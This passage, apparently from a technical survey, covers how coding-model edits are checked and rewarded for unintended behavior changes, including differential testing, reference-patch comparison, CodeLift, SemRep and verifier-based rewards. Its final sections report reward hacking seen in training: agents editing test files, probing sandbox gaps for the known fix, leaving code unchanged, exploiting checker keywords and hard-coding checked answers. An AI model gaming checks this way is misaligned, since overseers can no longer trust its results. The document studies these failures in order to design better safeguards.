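    assert outcome(new.parse_price, s) == outcome(old.parse_price, s)

# changed
assert outcome(old.parse_price, "1,299.00") is ValueError
assert outcome(new.parse_price, "1,299.00") == 1299.0
```

Edit A passes, and edit B fails on the empty string. A user can read and correct these few lines before the edit, which is harder to do with a verdict that a model reaches afterward.

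If all assertions hold, PatchGuru has the model generalize them and add edge cases. If one fails, a model reviews whether the code or the assertion is at fault. Without this review, the tool issued 195 warnings on the 400 pull requests, and Le-Cong and colleagues estimate that about 13% were correct. With the review, it issued 39 warnings, of which 24 (62%) were correct, compared with seven of Testora's 22 (32%).

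Part of that lead comes from bugs where the patch fails to complete the request, rather than making an unintended change. One marshmallow pull request made a validator accept addresses that begin with `file://` and contain no host name. It still rejected the same addresses when they began with `FILE://`, as the old version had, so comparing the two versions finds no difference. PatchGuru found the bug because it had written down what should change. Le-Cong and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 were of each kind, so the figures don't show how much better PatchGuru is at finding unintended changes.

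The tool also handles only edits to a single function. It produced a working program for 336 of the 400. Of its 15 false alarms, eight came from unrealistic inputs and three from wrong assertions. One of those three assertions required an empty set to print as `frozenset()`, even though the model had information that the developers wanted `frozenset({})`.

The unintended changes a check can catch depend on how narrow the boundary around the requested edit is. The table applies to a check that tries `"1,299.00"`, the empty string and a call with `tax=0.1`.

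| What may change | Edit A | Edit B | Edit D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Inputs on which the old code raised an error | Accepted | Accepted | Flagged |
| The function `parse_price` and its effects on callers | Accepted | Accepted | Flagged |
| Strings with a comma and orders that include one | Accepted | Flagged | Flagged |

A list of functions is the easiest boundary to write, and a tool could often derive it from the request. It catches edit D because the request never mentioned `order_total`. But the list has to allow for effects on callers, since edit A rightly changes the total of an order that contains `"1,299.00"`, and so it also allows the free item that edit B creates. Only the boundary drawn by input catches edit B, and that boundary takes the most thought to write.

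### Comparing three versions

Training tasks often come with a reference patch, which a check can use in place of the written boundary. Program repair researchers have long used human patches similarly. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (2019) describes how tests generated from human patches exposed 12 wrong patches that earlier studies had manually labeled correct.

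PatchDiff compares a model's patch only with the reference, which shows that they differ but not whether the model changed too much or too little. Comparing both with the old version can show which. *Invalidator* (2023) compares all three versions using invariants, which are statements that hold whenever a program runs. It treats invariants that hold in both the old, buggy version and the reference as correct behavior, and those that hold only in the buggy version as part of the error.

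The same reasoning works for single inputs. What follows is an analysis based on the definitions in the first section, and not a method with measured error rates. Let old(x), ref(x) and new(x) be the results of the old code, the reference patch and the model's patch on input x. The reference gives an estimate of R, the inputs that the request concerns:

R ≈ all x for which ref(x) ≠ old(x)

Putting this estimate into the preservation condition gives the test. The model's patch contains an unintended change on x if ref(x) = old(x) and new(x) ≠ old(x).

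With edit A as the reference, the possible outcomes are:

| Pattern | Meaning | Example | Old | Reference | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | The behavior is preserved. | Edit B on `"12.50"` | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Only new differs | The change is unintended. | Edit B on `""` | Error | Error | 0.0 |
| Only old differs | The model made the requested change. | Edit B on `"1,200.50"` | Error | 1200.5 | 1200.5 |
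| Only the reference differs | The requested change is missing. | Untouched code on `"1,200.50"` | Error | 1200.5 | Error |
| All differ | The model changed the behavior in another way. | A version that reads only up to the comma, on `"1,200.50"` | Error | 1200.5 | 1.0 |

The test accepts how edit B handles `"1,200.50"` but flags how it handles the empty string. It catches edit D if one of the inputs is a call that passes `tax=`, and it never flags edit C.

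A pass-to-pass test already works on this principle, and its failure on the model's patch matches the second row. The three-version test extends the principle to inputs that have no written expected result.

It would also remove the false alarms that Sarker and Lahiri traced to deliberate changes by developers. The reference differs from the old program on the inputs that triggered those alarms, so those inputs fall inside the estimated R. A training run can store the results from the old program and the reference on a set of inputs once and reuse them for every attempt at the task. Inputs chosen to expose the quirks of one attempt still need fresh runs of both programs.

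### When the reference is only one valid answer

The test treats the reference patch as the only correct reading of the request, but requests often allow several. Suppose a model's version of `parse_price` also accepts `"1'299.00"`, because Swiss shops separate thousands with an apostrophe. The old code and edit A both raise an error on that string, so the test reports an unintended change. But the user asked for "thousands separators" and might welcome the change.

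The opposite happens with `"12,50"`. A careful model might write code that accepts commas only between groups of three digits and still raises an error on this string. Because Edit A returns 1250.0, the test reports that a requested change is missing, even though the shop may need the error.

Such cases are common in real projects, and they were the main reason Wang, Pradel and Liu couldn't judge 51 of the 77 patches they inspected. The old version can settle the cases where the model changed something the developers had left alone, but not those where both changed the same behavior in different ways, which were the most common in the sample.

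The reference may also contain a regression. If a training task were built from the SciPy pull request for `differential_entropy`, the reference would return 2.5285 for the fourteen numbers. A model that made the same mistake would pass, while one that added the array support correctly would still return the old value of 2.3588, and the test would report a missing change. An accidental fix in the reference causes the same problem, because a model that leaves the unmentioned bug alone looks incomplete.

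These errors are a reason to treat the patterns differently. A penalty for only the second row, where the old code and the reference agree but the model's patch differs, would not apply to the model that kept 2.3588. It also wouldn't apply to the version that rejects `"12,50"`, as long as no other test requires 1250.0. It would still apply to the Swiss apostrophe and to any bug the model fixes by accident. A classifier like Testora's could check those remaining differences against the text of the request, but its mistakes would then affect the reward.

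## What happened when behavior checks were used as rewards

Coding agents are usually trained without any judgment of what the user intended. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward as 1 if an attempt's final patch passes every hidden test for the task and 0 otherwise. The hidden tests include old ones that passed before the edit, so this reward already penalizes any regression those tests detect.

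### All tests or nothing

The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose main reward is based on behavior checks. An attempt gets the full core score only if it passes all of the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Problems such as garbled output and faulty tool calls bring smaller penalties. The team also trained a judge model to mark attempts down for poor working habits, such as skipping the relevant regression tests after a fix. Failed attempts can still earn partial credit for finding the right files and passing some of the tests.

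On SWE-bench Pro, the finished model came second to Claude Opus 4.8 among the models the team compared. This ranking doesn't show how much the regression tests contributed, because the team also built over 100,000 new training environments, varied the agent's tools, and merged five specialized models into one.

The report is more informative about how easily a test-based reward can go wrong. In an early audit, about 16% of attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox (the isolated machine that runs the code) rather than the model. Some settings on these machines made the tests give wrong results on 6–7% of samples, so a correct patch could score as a failure. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

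### Rewarding the share of tests passed

An all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt at a task fails. A common remedy is to reward the *pass rate*, the share of tests that an attempt passes. This works badly for edits to existing code because most of the tests usually check old behavior.

Suppose a task has one fail-to-pass test and 99 pass-to-pass tests. An empty patch fails only the new test and scores 99%. A real fix that breaks two old tests scores 98%. If five of eight attempts return an empty patch, two make the fix but break two old tests, and one makes the fix cleanly, GRPO gives these advantages:

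| | Pass rate | Advantage with pass rate | Advantage with all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | 1.00 | +1.88 | +2.65 |
| Empty patch | 0.99 | +0.21 | −0.38 |
| Fix that breaks two old tests | 0.98 | −1.46 | −0.38 |

When the reward is the pass rate, training makes empty patches more likely even though one attempt solved the task. Without that attempt, the empty patch would have the highest reward in the group.

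Xu and colleagues give a real example from aiohttp, a Python library for web requests. The untouched code passed 65 of the task's 66 tests. An agent added the check that the issue asked for but forgot to import a name, so the code passed only 63 tests, fewer than before, even though the fix was partly done. The agent then added the import, and all 66 tests passed.

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding the pass rate helps when there is no old behavior to preserve. They trained three small models on 3,521 programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem, changing only the reward. For one of the models, they repeated the comparison with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

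| | One attempt: all or nothing | One attempt: pass rate | 16 attempts: all or nothing | 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Using the pass rate as the reward made no consistent difference to the share of test problems solved in one attempt, and slightly lowered the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts. It did make the rewards more varied, with at least three different values in 77.5% of the groups that had any difference at all. But a higher pass rate often didn't mean a program was closer to being correct. A slow brute-force program can pass many tests without being a step toward the right solution, while a nearly correct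 one with a small mistake can fail most of them. When no attempt in a group was fully correct, the resulting updates tended to cancel out.

Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either, and neither did using the pass rate as the reward for the first third of training and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward.

### How CodeLift weights the tests

Using the pass rate as the reward did more harm on repository tasks. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to resolve 4,455 issues from Python projects. When the reward was the raw pass rate, the model soon performed worse than before training, and they stopped the run. Near the end, 58.3% of the positive advantage went to patches that had left the pass rate unchanged.

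Their alternative, CodeLift, decides how much each test counts by looking at which attempts fail it:

1. It runs all the tests on the final patches of eight attempts at the same task.
2. It combines tests that give the same results on all eight patches into one test group, and combines patches that pass the same tests into one patch group.
3. For each test group g, it calculates d(g), the share of patch groups that fail it.
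4. It divides d(g) by the sum of these values over all test groups to get the weight w(g).

A patch's reward is the total weight of the test groups it passes. In the example with 100 tests, there are three patch groups: the empty patches, the clean fix, and the two fixes that each break two old tests (assuming they break the same two). The new test fails on one of the three patch groups, so its d is 1/3. The two broken old tests form a single test group, also with a d of 1/3. The other 97 tests pass on every patch and get no weight. The new test and the group of two broken tests therefore each get a weight of 0.5.

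Xu and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of two pass rates, one for fail-to-pass tests and one for pass-to-pass tests. The four rewards treat the example differently:

| | All or nothing | Pass rate | Harmonic mean | CodeLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Empty patch | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fix that breaks two old tests | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The harmonic mean no longer rewards the empty patch, but it barely penalizes breaking two old tests. In this group, CodeLift gives equally low scores for doing nothing and for breaking something.

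Counting by group also matters when several tests check the same thing. One pandas task was to add a warning when a program used any of three internal classes and remove those classes from a public list of names, while keeping an existing function, `make_block`, working. One patch added the warnings but left the list wrong and broke `make_block`. Another corrected the list and kept `make_block` working, but added no warnings. The first patch passed seven of nine tests because three of them checked the warnings, while the second passed six. CodeLift counted the three warning tests as one group and scored the first patch 0.375 and the second 0.625, so the patch without the regression scored higher.

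CodeLift also scores an agent's unfinished work. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, CodeLift saves a snapshot of the code and later runs the hidden tests on it. In a NumPy task, an agent's first change passed all eight hidden tests, but it then rewrote the same line and broke five of them. A reward based only on the final patch would have discouraged both steps. With snapshots, the first step got an advantage of +0.14 and the second got −0.52.

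| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| All or nothing | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Harmonic mean | 34.5% | 16.9% |
| CodeLift without snapshots | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| CodeLift | 38.3% | 20.2% |

These are the shares of issues resolved in one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, CodeLift beats the all-or-nothing reward by 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 5.3. The interval accounts for the choice of issues but not for variation between training runs, because Xu and colleagues trained each version only once. On SWE-bench Pro, another reward that weights tests by how often attempts pass them reached 19.5%, so CodeLift's exact formula may matter less there than giving less weight to easy tests.

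Xu and colleagues also tracked regressions during training by counting how often the pass rate fell from one snapshot to the next within an attempt. Late in training, these drops were rarer and smaller with CodeLift than with the all-or-nothing reward or with CodeLift without snapshot rewards. Part of the difference may be because the CodeLift run had fewer snapshots at which a drop could be counted. Over the whole of training, it had 1,047 intermediate snapshots at which test results had changed, compared with 5,741 for the version without snapshot rewards. The count of drops also includes damage that the agent repaired before finishing, and it covers only training tasks.

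Reweighting can't make up for a missing test, such as one that would catch edit B.

### Rewarding equivalent code

When the request is to refactor or speed up a program, the reward can require the program to behave as it did before. An early paper, *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning* (Palit and Sharma, 2024), trained models to move part of a Java method into a new method. The reward checked that the result parsed and compiled and that a detection tool recognized the refactoring, but it didn't check behavior. Adding this training to fine-tuning raised the number of unit tests that the CodeT5 model's code passed from 41 to 66 out of 122, leaving 56 that still failed. This reward can reduce the behavior changes that come with code that doesn't compile.

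Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SemRep*, rewarded preserved behavior directly. They trained in two stages, both with GRPO. In the first stage, the model rewrites a program in a different form and gets this reward, where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

α × [the new code compiles] + β × [it gives the same results as the original on every test]

Returning the original program would otherwise earn the full reward, so SemRep rejects exact copies. It still accepts versions that differ only in their comments or variable names, because Li, Song and colleagues think these changes may still help the model learn what the code does.

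In the second stage, the model also has to carry out an instruction:

α × [the new code compiles] + β × [it gives the same results as the original on the tests of behavior to preserve] + γ × [it passes the tests of the requested edit]

This reward follows the preservation condition closely, but only for inputs in the tests. Suppose the preservation tests for the order module include the empty string. Edit A then earns α + β + γ, edit B earns α + γ, and the untouched code earns α + β. Edit B therefore scores lower than the untouched code if β is larger than γ, but higher if γ is larger, despite the free item.

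Li, Song and colleagues compared SemRep with models given the same total amount of training on editing alone. On EditBench, a set of real editing requests, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B solved 57.4% with SemRep and 53.7% without it. The percentages fit a test set of 108 problems, which makes the difference four problems in a single run. A 7-billion-parameter model improved more, from 23.1% to 32.4%. Part of the larger model's gain came from writing an equivalent version of the code at test time and then editing that version. With one-step editing, it scored 55.6%.

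The results were clearer on KernelBench, where a model has to replace PyTorch code with faster GPU code that computes the same thing. On average, 37.6% of runs produced a correct program with SemRep, compared with 12.6% for the comparison model.

In one EditBench request, the two-step method preserved behavior that direct editing broke. The user asked for parallel calls in a function that sent a prompt to several language models one after another and returned their answers in the same order. Direct editing made the function return answers in the order they arrived, so the caller could no longer tell which model had given which answer. SemRep first moved the code for a single call into its own function, without changing behavior, and then ran the calls in parallel while keeping the order.

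### Rewards from a translation validator

A reward can also require a proof of equivalence. Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to optimize short functions in LLVM's internal language. They checked the results with Alive2, the tool described earlier that compares a function before and after an optimization. Their basic reward is:

r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b

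Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 accepts it, and m is 1 if it exactly matches the result of LLVM's own optimizer. The last term, b, is a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the text is to that result. For an answer in the right format, the possible rewards are:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| The same as LLVM's own result | 4 |
| Different, but accepted by Alive2 | 2 + b |
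| Not accepted by Alive2 | 1 + b |

If the model returns the input unchanged, the code is always equivalent, so it gets a reward of at least 2, more than any answer that Alive2 doesn't accept. Only the reward for matching LLVM's result gives the model a reason to do better. Once the model was reliable, Fang and colleagues replaced that reward with one for faster code.

Even with the similarity score, reinforcement learning often failed when applied directly to the original model, because too few of the model's answers passed Alive2. The researchers therefore collected its failed attempts and Alive2's error messages, and first trained the model to imitate the process of finding and correcting such mistakes.

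The model produced new code that Alive2 could verify less than 20% of the time before training and about 90% afterward. The optimized code ran 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, close to the 2.39 times that LLVM's hand-written optimizer achieved. In use, the original function can replace any answer that Alive2 rejects or can't check in time, so a mistake by the model loses the speedup but doesn't change what the program does.

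A comparable project, *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), used tests instead of proofs. It rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing tests and for producing code that ran faster than the output of the compiler gcc. The model's programs passed the tests 96.0% of the time and ran 1.47 times as fast as gcc's. The 96.0% can't be compared directly with LLM-VeriOpt's 90%, because passing tests is weaker evidence than a proof. Fang and colleagues point out that the model had gcc's optimized code in its prompt, and that without it the success rate fell to zero.

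### Rewards from a program verifier

A program verifier checks code against a written specification, so unlike a translation validator, it doesn't need an old version to compare with. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used a verifier as the reward for programs in Dafny, a language in which the specification is part of the source file. The model gets the specification and has to write the code and the hints, such as loop invariants, that the verifier needs to complete a proof.

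A verdict of "verified" or "not verified" has the same weakness as an all-or-nothing test reward. Ma and colleagues therefore give credit for partial proofs. The verifier breaks a proof into separate obligations, for instance that a result meets the specification or that the code never reads past the end of an array. The score Ω is a weighted average of the share of obligations that the program meets in each category. When the model writes the code, the weights are:

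- 1.0 for postconditions, which say what must be true when a function finishes
- 0.5 for preconditions and memory safety
- 0.25 for loop invariants and termination

If a task has four postconditions and two safety obligations, and the program fails one postcondition, then Ω = (1.0 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.83. Ma and colleagues count the obligations before the attempt begins, so a model can't raise its score by setting itself trivial ones. The full score is:

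score = Ω + 2 (if the proof is complete and honest) − 1 (if the model altered the specification) − 3 (if it told the verifier to assume something it should have proved)

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was trained with GRPO and tested on DafnyBench programs it hadn't seen in training. In the repair task, the model was given the code and had to write only the hints.

| Training | Writing code and proof | Repairing the proof |
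|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Reward with partial credit | 93.5% | 76.7% |

The figures are the shares of programs that the verifier accepted. Partial credit made by far the largest difference in the harder task. In that task, the model also had help from a second model trained only to write proof hints. Without it, the trained model reached 88.7%. Ma and colleagues selected each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same held-out programs, which probably inflates all the trained results slightly.

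A program that earns the full score meets its specification on every allowed input, but the reward doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. In DafnyBench, the model also writes the missing code from scratch, so there is no old version to preserve. The rise from 66.1% to 93.5% is therefore strong evidence that models can be trained with verifiers to write correct code, but it doesn't measure how carefully they edit.

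Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found that results depended heavily on the specifications. In a first run on Dafny problems, the share of programs that the verifier accepted rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because some programs met a weak specification without solving the problem it was supposed to describe. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its work over several rounds, the acceptance rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

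Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment that did involve editing existing code. They used issues from SWE-bench Verified and asked the model for two things: a patch for the repository, and a small verified program that captures the behavior the issue requires. The patch earned this reward:

share of failing tests fixed − share of passing tests broken + a bonus for fixing all of the former and breaking none of the latter

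In the example with 100 tests, an empty patch scores 0 and a fix that breaks two of the 99 old tests scores 0.98. So when there are many old tests, a regression lowers the score only slightly, and a clean fix scores higher mainly because of the bonus.

The share of held-out issues the model resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. In a run without the helper model, it went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend during training. The proof and the patch are separate pieces of work. Before training, 76.1% of the verified programs were complete but only 59.6% of the patches resolved their issue, so in at least 16.5% of attempts the model proved the right behavior and then submitted a patch that failed the tests.

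### Comparisons with diff size and counts of regressions

In one of the diff-size experiments described earlier, Zhu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward on the same tasks. Rewarding only small edits led to a higher pass rate, smaller edits and simpler code than rewarding only passed tests. On a complexity measure that counts branches and nesting, the model trained on tests alone added 0.68 points per repair, compared with 0.28 for the model trained on small edits alone and 0.19 for the model trained on both.

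The behavior reward did poorly here, but the comparison was narrow because nearly every correct repair was small and the behavior reward was only a set of ordinary tests. None of the runs described here compares diff size with a reward based on differential testing, equivalence or the public interface.

These papers also don't count the regressions in a model's finished edits before and after training when the request was to change behavior. LLM-VeriOpt comes closest for requests that allow no change at all, because every output that Alive2 accepts preserves the original behavior. But the remaining 10% or so of outputs aren't all regressions, since they can include invalid code, unchanged functions and cases Alive2 couldn't decide.

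Researchers who train agents to resolve issues already run the pass-to-pass tests on patches from both the original and the trained model, but they publish only the share of issues resolved. That share rose from 34.6% to 38.3% when CodeLift replaced the all-or-nothing reward. The model may have fixed more issues, broken fewer old tests, or both. Publishing the pass-to-pass failures separately would show which, and researchers already have most of the data they would need.

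## How the signals compare on cost, error and gaming

None of the studies described so far trained the same model on each of the five signals in turn, so the table combines results from separate studies with inferences from how each check works.

| | Project's tests | Differential testing | Proof of equivalence | Interface comparison | Diff size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | Usually seconds, sometimes many minutes | About 16 minutes and $0.04 with DiffTestGen | Up to about a minute per function, often without an answer | Seconds | A fraction of a second |
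| Graded score | Only if the reward counts the share of tests passed | Yes, as the share of inputs that agree | No | Partly, by number and severity of breaks | Yes |
| Typical miss | Behavior that no test checks | Inputs that nobody tries, and side effects | Anything the condition leaves out | Changes inside a function | Short, harmful edits |
| Typical false alarm | An old test that the request made obsolete | A requested change or an accidental fix | Equivalent code that the solver can't decide | A requested renaming | A harmless rewrite |
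| Needed beforehand | A test suite and a working build | Two working builds, inputs and some record of intent | A tool for the language and a condition on the inputs | A rule for what is public | The old text, and a known repair to measure excess |
| Raising the score without behaving better | Edit the tests, or handle only the tested cases | Make results unstable, or describe the change as intended | Return the code untouched | Keep a parameter but ignore it | Do nothing, or pack the change into fewer tokens |

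All five signals can miss edit B, which makes an empty price count as zero, but only the interface comparison is certain to miss it. The last row includes two behaviors that researchers have seen in models during training, editing tests and returning the code unchanged. The other entries are mostly inferences.

### What one pass through the data would cost

Zhu and colleagues trained on 4,141 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 66,256 attempts. Hu and colleagues report that DiffTestGen takes 15.86 minutes and $0.041 in model fees per pull request. Checking every attempt once at those rates would take:

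- 66,256 × 15.86 minutes ≈ 17,500 machine-hours
- 66,256 × $0.041 ≈ $2,700

A single machine would need two years. But the two numbers come from very different code. The functions in the first study are short and need no build, while the pull requests belong to large projects such as pandas and SciPy. The calculation therefore applies to a training set of that size made from whole projects. It also excludes the price of the machines, which would probably exceed the model fees.

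Ordinary tests take far less time than DiffTestGen. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents on real projects and timed 3,699 attempts. The average attempt took 920 seconds, including 36 seconds to run the tests. The median test time was 4 seconds; a few very slow runs pulled up the average. Adding DiffTestGen would roughly double the length of each attempt. That delay would matter because the part of the system that updates the model already spent 41% of its time waiting for attempts with one agent program and 66% with another.

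Running the checks in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the machine-hours. A thousand machines would finish in about 18 hours if the work divided evenly, but it rarely does. When Du and colleagues made each batch wait for its slowest attempt in a test run, the median stall lasted 38.7 minutes. They avoid these stalls by starting new attempts as soon as old ones finish, and a slow comparison could run the same way.

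Sharing builds saves work. Pradel found that Testora spends most of its time running tests, and that compiling the project takes a large part of this. The old version is the same for all 16 attempts at a task, so building it once per task takes 4,141 builds instead of 66,256. A new version that changes only Python files can often start from the same build. When Du and colleagues stored a finished image of each task's environment, the median setup time fell from 36.2 seconds to 1.04 seconds.

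The largest saving would come from writing the tests once per task. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with tests for the requested behavior. One model writes the tests for an issue, the system freezes them, and another model revises its patch until the patch passes or the rounds run out. The system reuses the tests across several repair runs. If DiffTestGen ran once per task instead of once per attempt, the fees would drop to about $170 and the generation time to about 1,100 hours. It writes about 34 tests per pull request. Assuming each takes a second to run, running them on every attempt would add about 630 hours, for a total of about 1,700 hours, or a tenth of the original time. Slower tests would reduce the saving.

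DiffTestGen normally has the diff when it writes tests, but shared tests written before the attempts can't target what one particular attempt did. They would catch edit B only if someone had already thought to test the empty string. A compromise would be to write tests for a few of the attempts and run them on the whole group. When Sarker and Lahiri pooled inputs across patches in this way, they caught more faulty patches but also flagged more correct ones.

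Reusing a bad test also spreads its mistakes to every attempt. Tao and colleagues ran the same repair model with tests from different sources. Without tests, it resolved 61.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Tests from an untrained Qwen model lowered this to 57.3%, and tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol raised it to 65.3%.

The penalty was smaller when the tests served as a training signal. A repair model trained on generated tests resolved 70.9% of the issues, compared with 72.6% for one trained on tests known to be correct. Generated tests can therefore be good enough to train on, at least for requested behavior. Neither result measures how well generated tests catch changes that nobody requested.

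### How false alarms add up

In Pradel's labeled set, Testora's classifier caught 15 of the 25 unintended differences (60%) and wrongly flagged about 11 of the 139 intended ones (8%). For every 1,000 differences, the same error rates give:

| Share that is unintended | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90 | 68 | 57% |
| 10% | 60 | 72 | 45% |
| 5% | 30 | 76 | 28% |
| 2% | 12 | 78 | 13% |
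| 1% | 6 | 79 | 7% |

If training works and the model makes fewer unintended changes, real catches will decrease while false alarms barely change, so a growing share of warnings will be wrong.

False alarms become more likely when several tests expose differences in the same patch. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 4,189 tests exposed differences in 350 pull requests, or about 12 per pull request. Suppose a check classifies each difference separately and penalizes the patch if any is classified as unintended. If the errors were independent, a patch with n intended differences would receive at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which is 8% for one difference, 34% for five and 63% for twelve.

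In practice, the classifier's errors are correlated, because several tests often expose the same difference and the classifier tends to judge them alike. Independent errors at 8% would have caused false alarms on up to 18 of the 70 pull requests that Hu and colleagues examined, but there were only two, so the 63% is closer to a worst case. Grouping tests that show the same difference and judging each group once should lower the risk further, though none of these studies measured that.

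Classifier errors harm training when they give equally good attempts different rewards. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task are correct, and each shows one intended difference that the classifier has an independent 8% chance of wrongly flagging. The chance of at least one false alarm in the group is 1 − 0.92¹⁶, or 74%. Without false alarms, all 16 attempts would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the group. With a single false alarm and rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO gives the flagged attempt an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 about +0.26 each. Most groups of correct attempts would therefore push the model in an arbitrary direction.

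If the classifier misreads the requested change, it may flag all 16 attempts, which makes their rewards equal, so the mistake cancels out. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an experiment that supports this distinction between errors shared by a whole group and errors on individual attempts. Reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation result within two points of an error-free run. Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

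### Random errors and systematic ones

Random errors partly average out over many attempts. Their combined effect depends on a number called J:

J = share of good attempts that earn the reward − share of bad attempts that earn it

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training as a kind of natural selection between good and bad ways of solving a task. As long as J is above zero, the good ones eventually predominate, and random errors mostly slow training. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero training favors the bad ones.

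If a reward relied on Testora's classifier, clean attempts would earn it 92% of the time and attempts with an unintended change 40% of the time. The difference, J, would be 0.52, so the model would learn roughly half as fast as it would with an error-free classifier. J is a better guide for training than precision because it doesn't depend on how common unintended changes are. Precision matters more to a reviewer who has to read the warnings.

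Experiments partly agree with the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model trained on mathematics still reached 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning. In programming experiments, misses also did more damage than false alarms at the same J. With J at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were misses and 16.0 when most were false alarms, compared with 20.8 for an error-free check. Testora's classifier tends to err toward misses.

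Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to cause or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers and deliberately broke the program that checked the answers. In one run, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, and its real success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of otherwise sensible reasoning, and its success rate stalled at 64.3%. Neither outcome could be predicted from the checker's initial error rate.

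Systematic false alarms did less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model switched to another format and caught up later. Switching was easy because the format had nothing to do with the arithmetic. A model that edits code may not have such an easy alternative. If a check penalizes every renaming, including the requested ones, the model can avoid the penalty only by leaving requests unfinished.

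A model learns to exploit a blind spot only when doing so earns more reward. If the tests never try an empty price, edits A and B earn the same reward, so training does not favor B. But if some hidden tests contain messy data on which a correct but clumsy edit crashes, an edit that turns every error into 0.0 might pass more of them. Each update would then make the model more likely to hide errors, in this task and perhaps in others. This is an inference from the arithmetic experiments, since none of them involved editing.

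Weak tests don't always lead to gaming. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training on leaky unit tests raised the reward by 8.37 points without hurting accuracy on held-out problems. The model apparently found no gaps worth exploiting, but a stronger model may find more. One checker in their review caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. An error rate measured before training can therefore be too low by the end of training.

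### Ways to score without behaving better

The most direct way to pass a test is to change it. Du and colleagues audited their training system and found that agents had edited test files in 2.4–19.4% of the cases checked. These rates are from before the defenses were added. Agents also looked for information about the known fix in places the sandbox had left open.

The team now withholds the tests until grading and undoes any edits to test files. It also hides the project's history while the agent works and restricts network access through a component that the agent can't modify. Du and colleagues don't claim that this stops every shortcut. Tao and colleagues are stricter and give zero reward to a patch that modifies a test. Undoing the edit seems fairer when the request includes updating the tests, because the agent isn't penalized for doing as asked.

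Some reward errors were not caused by the agent. In about 2.5% of the tasks that Du and colleagues inspected, the grading program applied the reference patch itself, so an attempt could pass whatever it contained. They removed those tasks, and also excluded the 2.4–7.1% of attempts that ended in machine failure. Differential testing needs to exclude such failures too, or a timeout on an overloaded machine will look like a change in behavior.

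The simplest way for a model to avoid unintended changes is to make no edit, and the model that Zhong and colleagues trained returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged. Training seems to have taught it to do this more often on harder tasks. Among the functions that a Qwen model had written, the untrained editor produced code that compiled for 23.9% of those the trained model left unchanged, compared with 34.3% of the rest. A user may well prefer an untouched file to a broken one, provided that the model reports that it has not made the edit.

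A subtler strategy is to behave correctly only on the cases that are checked. If the tests are fixed, a model that meets the same task many times can learn from the rewards which cases those are, even if it never sees the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark that asked models to find a general rule but checked only the answers for given examples. After training, one model listed the answers without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Using fresh inputs in each pass would make this strategy harder for an editing model, but would require generating and running new tests.

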